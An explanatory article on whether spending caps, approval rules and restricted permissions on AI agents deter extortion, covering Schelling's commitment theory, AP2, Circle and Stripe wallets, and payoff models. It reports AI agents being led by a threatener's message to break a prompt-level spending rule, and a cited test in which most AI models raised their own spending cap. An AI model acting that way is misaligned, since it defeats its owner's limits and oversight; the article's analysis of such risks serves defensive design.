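# Spending and Authority Limits on AI Agents as a Defence Against Extortion

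## Why being unable to pay can protect against threats

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as answering mail, booking travel, and ordering and paying for supplies. To guard against mistakes and fraud, people and companies that use agents normally cap their spending, require a person's approval for larger payments, and withhold some accounts or tools. These restrictions may also leave an agent unable to give in to a threat, and an old argument in bargaining theory holds that a party who cannot give in makes a poor target.

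Suppose an AI agent does the purchasing for a small design firm and can spend 50 dollars a day. Someone threatens to publish the private files of the firm's owner unless the agent pays 5,000 dollars by the following night. The agent cannot comply, because it would need 100 days to reach that sum even if it handed over its whole allowance every day.

Throughout, the owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, who sets its restrictions and holds the unrestricted money. The sender is the human or other AI agent making the threat. The concession is whatever the sender gets if the threat works. Here it is money, but it could also be data, access to a system, a signed promise or a public statement. A limit is any restriction on the agent, whether a payment cap, an approval requirement (the agent may act only after a named person agrees) or a restricted permission (the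 agent has no access at all).

### What counts as a threat

A threat here means a demand backed by harm that the threatener would not otherwise choose to cause. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking his business unless Bob leaves the local market. Alice has no other use for the advertisements, so if Bob stays, she has to waste money to make him worse off.

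The economist Thomas Schelling made the same distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone making a threat says he will do what he "would manifestly prefer not to do" if the moment came (Schelling, 1980 reprint), while someone giving a warning only points out what he would have reason to do anyway. For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, but telling him that you will shoot him is a threat, because most people who say it would much rather not shoot.

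Hard bargaining also differs from a threat, though the difference is harder to define. Suppose a reader badly wants a first edition of *On Liberty* and the owner asks a very high price. The reader may feel squeezed, but if he doesn't buy the book, he is no worse off than before. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, a philosophical paper that uses this example, explains that many theories of coercion need a baseline because they ask whether the demand leaves a person worse off than she would have been without it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, similarly measures extortion against a "default option" and concedes that the notion is vague. The difficulty is that extortion has the same payoff structure as a trade. Once the threat has been made, both sides do better if the money is paid than if the harm happens.

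Whether a limit can help the design firm depends on how the message is classified. The message is a threat because publishing the files takes effort, exposes the sender to the police, and earns nothing once the owner has refused. A sender who expects no money therefore has a reason not to send it. A journalist who holds the same files and means to print them will do so whatever the agent can afford. A supplier who wants 5,000 dollars for a rush order loses a sale if the agent can't pay. If the sender has another buyer for the files, the message is partly a threat and partly an offer to let the owner outbid that buyer, and a cap on the agent deters only the part that depends on the owner's money.

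### Schelling's argument

Before making a threat, a sensible threatener weighs what he may gain against the effort and risk involved, including those of carrying out the threat if the target refuses. If he knows that the target cannot hand over what he wants, he has nothing to gain and no reason to make the threat. This holds even if the target lacks the courage or desire to resist.

Schelling described a paradox of bargaining, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He writes that a person could in principle evade extortion by drugging his brain, conspicuously isolating himself, "getting his assets legally impounded", or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. He finds the same logic in an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off pirates raiding the coast. The law looks cruel to the pirates' victims, but it could protect the coast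 because pirates have less reason to threaten people who dare not pay.

Being unable to pay can protect a target in a way that resolving not to pay may not. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two parties who can predict each other perfectly. The target might resolve never to pay, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might give up. It is just as plausible that the threatener commits to carrying out the threat and the target, foreseeing that, pays. The essay offers no obvious solution. If the target truly cannot pay, however, the threatener's commitment cannot produce the money. It remains uncertain whether the inability is real and whether the threatener knows about it.

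For the same reason, the defence has to be in place before the threatener commits himself. Schelling writes that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger arrives with a threat that the sender can no longer take back. At that point, being unable to pay only guarantees the harm.

### Limited authority, agents and unreachable people

Among the devices in Schelling's book, limited authority comes closest to a spending cap. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, the article that became the book's second chapter, imagines a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer who would like to pay 16,000. Declaring "I won't go higher" persuades nobody. But suppose a board of directors authorises an agent to pay 16,000 dollars and not a cent more. The directors cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot exceed his authority, and the seller knows all of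 this. The seller can then take 16,000 or keep the house. (If the seller has already bound himself to a higher price, the two are stuck.)

The same article gives a second version of the example, which is more worrying for AI agents. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, pointing out that otherwise he will sell at 16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling writes that the bet's effect is to "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". This helps the buyer only to the extent that the third party is harder to reach or has less reason to concede. In the case of the design firm, the owner can release the agent. Her address may well be in the stolen files, and she has more reason to concede than anyone because the files are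 hers.

Schelling also treats the use of a bargaining agent as a tactic in its own right. A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see this. His extreme case is a messenger who carries an offer with a deadline and is sent so far away that new instructions couldn't reach him in time. An AI agent is in almost the opposite position, because it can message its owner in a second even if its instructions are perfectly rigid.

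A target is also protected if the threat cannot reach it. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect ransom if he has no way to contact the victim's friends or relatives. Schelling offers, as "a perhaps impractical suggestion", a law confining all of a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs. Conversely, opening a channel can give someone a reason to make a threat. In Schelling's retelling of *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the man's sister comes to plead for him, because only then is there someone to threaten. An agent that reads a public inbox and forwards anything alarming to its owner gives a threatener a way to reach her that he might otherwise have had to find himself.

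Schelling points out that being unreachable also has a serious flaw. If the threatener wrongly believes that his message will arrive, he may make the threat, hear nothing, and have to carry it out, which harms both sides. So the target's inability to receive or comply with a threat has to be public. In Schelling's day, some trucks carried signs reading "Alarm and lock system not subject to the driver's control". The lock prevents a driver from opening the truck at gunpoint, and the sign is meant to deter robbers from trying.

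One of his examples shows where the comparison with a robbery fails. A holdup man whose rich victim carries no cash "can make nothing of his opportunity" unless he takes a hostage while he waits for the money, and he must then find a way to return the hostage without getting caught. Carrying no cash therefore protects against robbers who have to leave quickly. The sender of the message to the design firm already holds the files hostage, and can keep them with little effort or risk while the owner finds 5,000 dollars.

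### Three conditions for a commitment

A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choices that the other side can see and that nobody can undo in time. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on how AI systems might bind themselves, defines commitment mechanisms as ways to tie oneself to future actions "in externally credible ways". Its example is a driver in a game of chicken (two cars head for each other and the one who swerves loses) who visibly throws out his steering wheel. Schelling's story of the board and the house contains everything such a restriction needs, and for a limit on an AI agent it comes to this:

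- The limit really binds: the agent cannot make the concession by any route.
- Nobody can lift the limit in time, meaning before the threatener's deadline or within the period for which he is willing to wait.
- The threatener knows both of these things before he makes the threat.

A spending cap protects against threats only if it covers everything the threatener might want, the owner cannot raise it in response to a threat, and the threatener knows about it. A cap of 50 dollars a day may limit spending perfectly and still leave the agent free to email the customer list or sign a contract, and a threatener who learns this can demand one of those instead. If the owner can raise the cap from her phone, the threatener only needs to make sure she hears about the threat. If the cap is firm but secret, the threatener will send his message anyway, and the owner gets the worst result because her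 files are published and she has no chance to buy them back. Schelling says that limiting an agent's authority is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side fully understands the limit.

Schelling observes that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because secrecy is mandatory. A voter who could choose to reveal her ballot could face a demand to reveal it. Similarly, a limit on an AI agent gives the agent's owner little protection if she can lift it whenever she likes, because an extortionist can demand that she lift it.

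### Whether an owner's limit meets them

The best-known attempt to protect people by making them unable to pay is the asset freeze, a court or state order that stops a kidnap victim's family from using its own money to pay a ransom. Supporters, especially in Italy, expected kidnappers to stop taking hostages if they knew the families could not pay.

A freeze and a spending cap both stop an agent from paying, but they differ in who imposes them and on whom. The state freezes the money of the people who would want to pay, and those people cannot revoke the order. The owner of an AI agent restricts only the agent, leaves her own accounts untouched, and can lift the cap if she changes her mind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 survey, notes that commitments in general, when made through AI agents, may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. It adds that the same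 ability to commit would make an agent's threats more credible too. For the design firm, the question is whether a limit that the owner sets on the agent alone restricts the right things, stays in place long enough, and is known to the threatener. If it fails on any of these, the cap may still save the firm from losing 5,000 dollars through the agent, but the threatener can turn to the owner instead.

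Surrogate goals, which Oesterheld and colleagues study, are another way to protect an agent's principal from threats. They redirect a threat toward something the principal does not mind losing. A spending or authority limit does not change what is threatened, and can work only by leaving the threatener nothing to collect.

Today's limits were designed to contain mistakes, such as an agent ordering a thousand chairs instead of ten, and fraud, such as a fake invoice. A cap works against both even if it is secret and the owner can raise it in a moment, but secrecy and easy changes are defects when someone is making threats. The idea that limits on agents also work as commitments is an inference from Schelling's argument, and it needs testing against how the limits operate and how people who make threats behave.

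## Payment caps, approval rules and restricted permissions in current AI agents

As of late 2026, the owner of an AI agent can cap its payments, approve each purchase, or block it from particular payees and accounts. Whether these controls would stop an agent from giving in to a threat depends partly on whether they exist only in the agent's instructions or are enforced by a service the agent has to go through. An owner may never notice the difference in ordinary use.

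### Instructed limits and enforced limits

Suppose the owner of the design firm writes "Never spend more than 50 dollars a day" into her agent's standing instructions, then gives it the firm's credit card, which has a limit of 10,000 dollars. The instruction becomes part of the prompt, the text given to the language model behind the agent before it acts. The model will usually follow it. But the model also receives the threatener's message, and if that message leads the agent to prioritize saving the files over following the rule, it can enter the card number and pay 5,000 dollars. The bank doesn't know about the instruction, so it has no reason to stop the payment.

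If she instead gives the agent a wallet whose provider rejects anything above 50 dollars a day, the agent may reach the same conclusion and try to pay, but the payment will fail. A limit given only as an instruction resembles the buyer's declaration, in Schelling's story of the house, that he won't go higher. A limit the provider enforces is closer to the board's authorisation, though here one person with a phone holds the board's power.

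Many agents could have both a spending instruction and a wallet cap. A firm might tell its agent to stay under 50 dollars but set the wallet's cap at 500 to allow for the occasional large order. The agent normally spends less than 50 dollars, but a threatener who persuades it to ignore the instruction can collect 500, so the cap is the limit that matters for extortion.

Instructions can cover anything the owner can put into words, including rules no payment provider could enforce, such as "Don't send client files to anyone outside the firm." Enforced limits hold only if the agent cannot change them. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, found that nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap in at least one run of a test on a commercial agent wallet. To judge a limit as a defence against threats, an owner therefore has to ask what would happen if the agent did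 everything it could to comply with a threat.

### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published specification that lets a shopping agent prove to sellers and payment companies that its user has authorised a purchase. In *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the proof consists of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of authority. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers paying for it. If the user is present, she reviews and approves the finished order. If she is absent, the agent may complete a purchase that satisfies constraints she signed beforehand.

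AP2's *Life of a Transaction*, an older account of the protocol, has the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below 100 dollars. Under the current version, her agent would buy them like this:

1. The agent drafts the constraints (these shoes, less than 100 dollars) as "open" mandates, which do not yet refer to a particular order.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that must work without a language model, shows the constraints to the user, and she signs them. The mandates contain her agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. They should also expire as soon as the task allows.
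3. The agent finds the shoes at 95 dollars. The merchant signs the order, and the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that exact order.
4. The agent presents both the user's mandates and its own. The user's credential provider, such as her digital wallet, compares the payment with the payment constraints, and the card network may do so as well. The merchant compares the order with the checkout constraints.
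5. If a check fails, whoever ran it sends back an error and the purchase stops. The agent may present further open mandates only after such a rejection, which keeps it from approving several orders on one authorisation.

The checks in step 4 must run in deterministic code, meaning software that applies fixed rules, even if the merchant uses a language model for its other dealings. AP2's designers treat the agent itself as a potential attacker, so they do not rely on it to respect the constraints.

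This system is awkward for an extortionist because the agent has no general balance to hand over, only permission to buy a certain sort of thing. To collect anything, he would have to act as a merchant and sign an order that fits the constraints, for less than 100 dollars. If he also had to deliver the shoes, he would earn only what an ordinary seller earns. But the protection depends on how narrow the user's signed constraints are. If she lets her agent buy "anything the business needs, up to 5,000 dollars", the extortionist can disguise his demand as an invoice for consulting.

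The user can lift the limit by signing a new mandate. The rules set no waiting period, so this takes only as long as reading the screen. In the older account, a merchant who is unsure whether he can fulfil a request can also require the user to come back and confirm the details, which gives a payee a way to involve the owner.

A merchant can see some of the constraints. The older design sent the merchant the user's intent in plain language, which in the shoe example would include the price ceiling. In the current version, the agent must disclose only the constraints that the other party needs to check the purchase. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider and the payment companies, so a price ceiling that appears only there need not reach the merchant. In either version, a merchant who learns the limit does so when the agent is already trying to buy something. Someone who sends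 a threatening email has no order to fill and learns nothing from the protocol.

### Transfer limits in Circle's agent wallets

An agent wallet from Circle, which issues the digital dollar token USDC, holds a general balance that the agent can pay from at any time, within rules the owner sets. Circle splits the wallet's cryptographic key into two shares and exposes neither to the agent. The agent operates the wallet by sending commands through a program called Circle CLI.

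The owner can set spending caps in Circle's program per transaction, per day, per week and per month. An owner who sets caps must set all four, and each must be at least as large as the cap for the next shorter period. If the owner sets none, a default cap of 100 USDC a month applies. Circle rejects any request that exceeds a cap, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

Weekly and monthly caps help against a patient threatener. If the design firm allows 50 dollars per transaction, 50 a day, 200 a week and 400 a month, the agent would need more than a year to hand over 5,000 dollars, compared with 100 days with only the daily cap. A monthly cap alone does little against small demands with short deadlines. Under the default, for example, the agent could pay a threatener 100 dollars at once on the first of the month.

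Circle also lets the owner restrict whom the agent pays. A recipient allowlist permits transfers only to the addresses on it, and a blocklist forbids transfers to the addresses on it. An allowlist protects against a stranger better than any cap, because the agent cannot send the stranger any money. It does not help against a threatener who is already on the list, such as a supplier with a grievance. Each list covers a single blockchain, so an owner whose agent uses several has to repeat the setup for each. Circle also screens all transfers against sanctions lists, which would stop payments to some criminal groups even if the owner had not blocked them.

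An owner who sets only the caps leaves some gaps:

- The caps count USDC and EURC, Circle's euro token. The wallet can also hold other tokens, such as ether, and moving those does not use up the allowance.
- The caps do not restrict which contracts (programs on a blockchain) the agent can call. Circle recommends adding a contract allowlist on every blockchain that the agent uses.
- An agent can grant an "approval" that lets another address withdraw tokens later. Circle counts the full amount of an approval against the cap when the agent submits it, but a new policy does not revoke approvals that already exist, and the holder of an old one can use it outside Circle without any check. An owner who lowers the cap to 50 dollars after her agent has approved 3,000 is still exposed to the 3,000.

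To raise a cap, the owner resets the old one, enters a new one and confirms the change with a one-time code that Circle emails her. This takes a few minutes. The agent makes payments through the same program, so the emailed code is the main way to tell the owner's change from one made by the agent. This check is weak if the agent can read that mailbox.

Circle documents a command that shows the wallet's operator which limits apply and whether they are custom or default. Circle describes nothing comparable for the recipient of a payment.

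### Approval of each purchase in Stripe's Link wallet

In late April 2026, the payments company Stripe opened Link, its consumer wallet, to AI agents. At launch, a person had to review every request. Stripe's announcement, Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, described spending limits and purchases without individual approval as future plans.

According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the approval process starts when the agent creates a spend request with an amount, a seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters, which the customer reads when deciding. She approves or declines on the Link website or in its app. Stripe says that with Muse, Meta's personal agent, she does so in the chat. If she approves, Link issues a card number or payment token that works once, and the agent never sees her real card or bank details. If she does not respond within 30 minutes, the request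 expires. If shipping or tax pushes the price above the approved amount, the agent has to raise the amount and ask her again.

The agent therefore cannot pay anyone without the customer's approval. In effect, it has a spending cap of zero and a quick way to ask for more. An agent facing a threat could put the demand into a spend request, and the customer would read about the threat in the request's explanation.

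The rule that customers must approve every purchase has begun to loosen. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* offers customers a choice between approving the amount of each purchase and approving a budget that the agent can spend at its discretion. But Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported on 19 October that each purchase still required approval and the budget option was still to come. BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* describes a related feature that Stripe has opened to selected users in the United States. They can deposit money in advance for purchases made by Instinct, an AI shopping service, and the deposit limits the loss.

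Stripe has also added limits per transaction, per day and per thirty days, any of which may be unlimited. Its documentation does not specify who sets them. An agent can look up each limit and how much of it has been used, so it could quote these figures to a threatener, who would have only the agent's word for them. A seller gets a card number or token for the purchase but is not told the customer's limits, and could at most infer something about them from a declined charge.

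Exame also reports Stripe's figure that agent purchases through Link grew 38-fold in a month, though Stripe did not disclose the number of purchases. If most of those customers move from approvals to budgets, the typical agent will go from being unable to pay a threatener anything without asking to being able to pay a modest sum.

### The three designs side by side

| | AP2, user absent | Circle agent wallet | Stripe's Link wallet |
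|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The user, by signing constraints | The owner; otherwise Circle's default of 100 USDC a month | The customer, by approving or declining each request |
| What enforces it | Fixed code at the credential provider, the merchant and, where one is involved, the card network | Circle's service, which rejects requests outside the rules | Link, which issues a payment credential only after approval |
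| Who can lift it, and how fast | The user, as soon as she signs a new mandate | The owner, within minutes, using an emailed code | The customer, as soon as she approves a new or larger request |
| Whether the payee can see it | Partly, once the agent presents an order | Circle describes no way to do so | No, though a declined charge may give a hint |
| What the agent can pay alone | One purchase within the constraints | Any amount up to the tightest cap | Nothing, unless the customer has funded or approved a budget |

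All three designs enforce their limits outside the language model, which makes them much stronger than an instruction in a prompt. They are weaker on the other two conditions for a commitment, because the owner can lift each limit in minutes and a threatener has no reliable way to learn about it beforehand.

The designs differ in how much a threatener can get from the agent alone and in whether the owner becomes involved. If the owner must approve each purchase, the threatener gets nothing from the agent alone, but any serious attempt to pay will reach the owner. A Circle wallet with a small balance and an allowlist may also leave him with nothing, and the payment can fail without the agent contacting anyone. The second arrangement has some advantage for an owner who would rather not be drawn into a negotiation, even though it sounds less careful.

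### Concessions other than money

Payment services can limit an agent's payments, but they cannot stop it from sending files, giving someone access to an account, accepting contract terms or publishing a statement.

Some current products combine tight control over purchases with broad permissions elsewhere. techAU's *Grok Bot can now go shopping with your money* describes an agent from the AI company xAI that asks its user to approve every spend request. The agent also runs on a cloud computer with a browser, files and a terminal, and can sign in to the tools its user works with. The approval step for payments does not restrict what it does there. If someone threatened the user and demanded a document, the agent would not need a spend request to send it.

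A business can also lose money through actions that aren't usually considered spending, such as refunds. Anthropic's Claude Duet, an application for small businesses, requires the owner's approval for each purchase, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. Through a separate connection to Stripe, its users can also issue refunds and change prices. A customer who has paid 1,200 dollars for a finished job might threaten to post 50 false reviews unless he gets the money back. An approval rule for purchases does not by itself cover that refund, so the owner would have to check whether a separate rule does.

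A cap works on money because it can limit a payment to a small part of the demand. Fifty dollars is one per cent of what the threatener in the running example asked for, and he would probably regard it as a failure. There is no obvious equivalent cap for a client list, because a single email can carry the whole list. A limit on the number of emails or the size of attachments would barely slow the agent down.

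These concessions also differ in how far the firm can undo them. It cannot take back a client list, which may supply material for new threats against the clients or the firm. Access to a folder exposes whatever the firm adds to it until somebody notices and revokes the access. The firm may be able to challenge a contract, but only if it notices the problem and can show that it agreed under threat. It can take down a false statement, though some readers will already have seen it. Any of these concessions could be worth more to a threatener than 50 dollars.

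Access systems can also limit what an agent reads and does. A business that uses Stripe's accounts for agents decides which accounts and data an agent can reach, whether it can only read or also act, and when a transfer needs a person's approval, according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* (2026). One user, the sole employee of a platform for children's creative projects, has an agent that reviews balances, failed payments and refunds each morning and sends him a report. He plans to let it pay contractors, with his approval for every payment. Stripe's *Link Agent Wallet* explains that Link also has separate permissions for paying and for reading a customer's financial data, so an owner can grant one without the other. Such settings restrict access to data roughly as an allowlist restricts payments. They require the owner to think of each permission as something a stranger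 might demand, which people don't usually do when setting up an office assistant.

### One agent's permissions, worked through

In an extension of the design firm example, the firm's agent has grown from a purchasing assistant into a general one. The firm and the figures are invented, but the permissions are the kinds that the products above offer or that an office assistant would need. The agent's wallet allows it to spend up to 50 dollars a day and 400 a month, and the provider enforces both caps.

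| Permission | Ordinary use | What a threatener could demand | Does the cap stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay from the wallet | Paper, ink, software | 5,000 dollars by tomorrow night | Yes, except for 50 dollars a day |
| Issue refunds | Faulty print orders | His own 1,200 dollars back | No |
| Read and send email | Client correspondence | The client list with contact details | No |
| Share folders | Delivering finished work | Lasting access to all current projects | No |
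| Accept supplier terms | Subscriptions, deliveries | A one-year contract with a company he controls | No |
| Post on the firm's website | News and portfolio | A false statement about a competitor | No |
| Pass tasks to the bookkeeping agent | Paying invoices | Payment of a false invoice | No, the other agent's cap applies |

Suppose a threatener demands 5,000 dollars and the agent cannot pay. If he knows or guesses that the agent can also accept contracts, he might send one for "image licensing" at 400 dollars a month for twelve months, nearly the original sum, and demand that the agent accept it by the evening. The cap on the agent's wallet does not prevent this, because the wallet pays nothing that day. The invoices arrive later and look like any others, and the firm pays them from its main account.

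Passing tasks between agents creates a similar route around a cap. If an agent with a 50-dollar cap can send requests to a bookkeeping agent that can pay invoices of up to 2,000 dollars, a threatener who controls the first agent's behaviour may in practice face the higher cap. This depends on whether the bookkeeping agent checks each invoice against an order before paying it.

The owner can close most of these routes with enforced limits. She can remove the refund permission, allow folder sharing only with addresses she has listed, and let the agent draft contracts and posts but not accept or publish them. The bookkeeping agent can refuse any invoice that has no matching order. These limits are less convenient for the firm, because she must again handle every refund, signature and post herself, and the agent was meant to save her that work. Requiring her approval for these actions instead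 would keep the agent useful, but she would then get requests on her phone to approve concessions that the stricter limits would have blocked.

Email is the hardest permission to restrict. An agent that can read client files and reply to messages can put the files' contents in a reply. A list of approved recipients helps against strangers, but an agent that can write only to people a firm already knows would be little use for correspondence. The firm could also split the work between two agents, so that one reads outside mail but has no access to client files, and the other has access to the files but cannot write to anyone outside. Someone who threatened the first agent could then get very little from it.

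## When a payment cap makes a threat unprofitable

The payment cap needed to make a threat unprofitable depends on how likely the agent is to pay and how much the threat costs to make. The calculation below is this reference's own simplification, and its numbers are illustrative. It includes only what the threatener can get from the agent, not what he might get by turning to the owner next.

### The threatener's calculation

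Let c be the cap, the most the agent can pay; a the chance that the agent pays a demand within the cap; and k the cost of making the threat, including the average cost of punishment. Suppose that threatening the design firm takes 20 dollars' worth of effort and carries a one in 1,000 chance of a 20,000 dollar penalty. The penalty then costs the threatener 20 dollars on average, so k is 40 dollars.

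On average he collects a × c, so the threat pays if a × c is more than k. If the agent refuses, he may also have to spend something on carrying out the threat. Call that cost e. His average profit is then:

a × c − (1 − a) × e − k

For a bluffer who never carries out his threats, e is zero, apart from any damage to his reputation.

Take e = 0, a = 0.5 and k = 40 dollars. An agent that controls 5,000 dollars and has no cap is worth 0.5 × 5,000 − 40 = 2,460 dollars to the threatener. With a cap of 50 dollars, the same agent is worth 0.5 × 50 − 40 = −15 dollars. A threatener who knows this leaves the agent alone, even though the agent would still give in half the time.

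The threat breaks even when the cap equals k divided by a, which is 80 dollars here. If the threatener also spent 20 dollars carrying out each refused threat, the break-even cap would rise to 100 dollars. Owners can therefore set a higher cap without making threats profitable when threats cost more to make or carry out.

An example in *Factors of extortion scenarios* shows how much the size of the payment can matter. Alice and Bob each own 10,000 dollars, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her 500 dollars to press. She demands 1,000 dollars. If making the threat costs nothing and she always presses the button after a refusal, she profits on average only if Bob would pay more than one time in three. If Bob could pay at most 100 dollars, he would have to pay more than five times in six.

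For some threateners, e is negative because they gain from carrying out the threat. Governments that refuse to bargain over hostages have run into this problem. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, studied when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that such a policy works only if hostage takers gain solely from concessions. A fanatical group may benefit from a failed mission because it advertises the cause. If publishing the design firm's files would win the sender attention he values at 100 dollars, he comes out 60 dollars ahead even when the agent can pay nothing. No cap deters him, and his message is closer to a warning than a threat, since he would want to publish anyway.

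### Cheap threats sent in bulk

The 50 dollar cap protects the agent in the main example because a threat costs 40 dollars to make. Suppose instead that someone uses software to send the same threat to thousands of agents for 10 cents per attempt, and only one agent in twenty pays because a generic threat is less convincing. With a cap of 50 dollars, each attempt still earns 0.05 × 50 − 0.10 = 2.40 dollars on average, and 100,000 attempts earn 240,000 dollars. The break-even cap is 2 dollars, which is too low for an agent that buys paper and ink.

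The table shows how often an agent can pay before a threat becomes profitable. Each figure is k/c, with e set to zero.

| Cap | Agent must pay less often than this if a threat costs 40 dollars | Agent must pay less often than this if a threat costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 dollars | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 500 dollars | 8% | 0.02% |
| 50 dollars | 80% | 0.2% |
| 5 dollars | Any rate will do | 2% |

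When threats are expensive to make, a low payment cap can keep them unprofitable even if the agent often gives in. When they are cheap, even a low cap works only if the agent almost never pays.

Data on human victims suggest that such low rates are hard to reach. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) studies ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. It reports estimates that between 2 and 40 per cent of victims of CryptoLocker, an early and successful example, paid the ransom. Even at 2 per cent, a threatener who spent 10 cents per attempt and faced a 50 dollar cap would make an average profit of 90 cents per attempt. AI agents may pay more or less often than people do, and the next section describes experiments relevant to this question.

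Cartwright and colleagues similarly conclude that only near-perfect protection would deter ransomware criminals. In their model, potential victims spend money on making attacks fail, and the criminal gives up only if the chance of failure is at least C / (F + C), where C is the ransom and F is what a failed attack costs him. They note that F is probably very small, since sending another fraudulent email costs almost nothing. If the ransom is 50 dollars and a failed attack costs 10 cents, at least 99.8 per cent of attacks have to fail before he gives up.

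AI may lower these costs further. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled how AI changes the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack for nine kinds of cyberattack. They estimated that the AI systems available at the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine, and that AI contributed to both the quantity and the quality of attacks. The estimates come from experts and from language models simulating experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. If AI reduces the cost of writing a convincing threat from 40 dollars to 4, the break-even cap in the main example falls from 80 dollars to 8.

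Software can write a threat for almost nothing, but stealing a firm's files may still take work, and a threat backed by real files is more likely to succeed. An owner therefore faces both cheap threats that rarely work and expensive ones that often do. A cap of 50 dollars may deter the expensive threats but leave the cheap ones profitable.

### Caps that reset

A cap of 50 dollars a day limits each day's payment but not the total. If the threatener can return every day, and an agent that pays once keeps paying, he collects 500 dollars over ten days. If *a* is still 0.5, the threat is worth 0.5 × 500 − 40 = 210 dollars to him. Two days are enough to make it profitable, since 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 dollars.

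The 210-dollar figure assumes that the agent makes the same choice every day. If it decides afresh each day, with an even chance of paying, and the threatener gives up at the first refusal, he collects about 50 dollars on average and still makes a profit of about 10.

A victim who thinks ahead might refuse to pay on the first day, because paying someone who will be back tomorrow doesn't end the threat. In the ransomware models of Cartwright and colleagues, a victim who expects the criminal to take the money and keep the files locked has no reason to pay, so the criminal does better by building a reputation for keeping his word. A threatener can avoid this problem by asking for instalments from the start. For example, he might promise to keep the firm's files private for as long as the agent sends 50 dollars a day, or to delete them after 100 payments. Each payment then gets the agent at least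 another day of privacy.

Giving in may also attract new threats. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, a study of many firms over several periods, starts from the observation that paying gives attackers a reason to launch more attacks, on the firm that paid and on others. In the formula, a payment leads the threatener to raise his estimate of a. If he becomes certain that the agent will pay, he makes a profit of 10 dollars on a new threat that costs him 40 dollars, even if he can collect only once, and the break-even cap falls from 80 dollars to 40.

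A patient threatener's gain depends on the total the agent can pay before somebody notices and stops it. The weekly and monthly caps on the design firm's wallet help, but with a monthly cap of 400 dollars the agent is still worth up to 0.5 × 400 − 40 = 160 dollars to him within the month. To make the threat unprofitable, the owner would have to keep the total below 80 dollars, either with a much lower monthly cap or by checking payments every evening. Someone who sees an unexplained payment of 50 dollars on the first day can stop any further payments.

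A firm that runs several agents has the same problem within a single day. If it has ten agents with 50 dollars each, and one threat makes either all of them pay or none, the threatener again expects 210 dollars. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that splitting into many subagents could protect a target, since each has less to hand over, but notes that a threatener might threaten all of them at once. A daily cap shared by all the agents would solve this problem.

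### Concessions with no price limit

The formula works for any concession if c is replaced by v, the concession's value to the threatener. The payment cap then no longer affects the result. For example, if an agent has a 50 dollar payment cap but can issue refunds, a customer who wants a 1,200 dollar refund expects to gain 0.5 × 1,200 − 40 = 560 dollars from a threat.

Data are harder to price because their value depends on who gets them. A stranger may have no use for the firm's client list, while a competitor might value it at 2,000 dollars. Even if the agent gave up the list only one time in ten, a competitor making a threat that costs 40 dollars would expect a profit of 0.1 × 2,000 − 40 = 160 dollars.

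The threatener makes whichever demand brings him the most, so lowering the payment cap from 500 dollars to 50 does little if the agent can still hand over something worth 2,000. To deter him, the owner has to make every possible demand unprofitable. She could do this for the client list by removing the agent's access to it, which sets v to zero for that demand, or by making the agent so unlikely to release it that a falls below 2 per cent.

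### Why demands settle at the cap

The examples so far assume that the threatener demands the whole cap. Published models of kidnapping explain why he would, and why a cap may make an agent more willing to pay.

The economist Reinhard Selten described the best-known of these models in *A simple game model of kidnapping* (1976). As Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping Model*, restate it, the game runs as follows:

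1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage. If he does, he demands a ransom, D.
2. The family offers an amount, C, between zero and D.
3. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage out of anger. The chance of this is r × (1 − C/D), where r is a number between 0 and 1. (Selten calls it a, but here a already stands for the chance of payment.)
4. Otherwise, the kidnapper decides whether to accept the offer and release the hostage.
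5. The police catch him with probability q. If he has released the hostage, the family gets its money back.

The kidnapper's bargaining power comes from the anger in step 3. Killing the hostage earns him nothing, so a purely calculating kidnapper would accept any offer above zero, and the family, knowing this, would offer almost nothing.

Let W be what the family would lose if the hostage died, expressed in money. In Selten's solution, the family pays in full any demand up to r/(1 + r) × W/(1 − q). Above that point it offers less as the demand rises, and eventually offers nothing. The kidnapper does best by demanding the highest amount that the family will pay in full.

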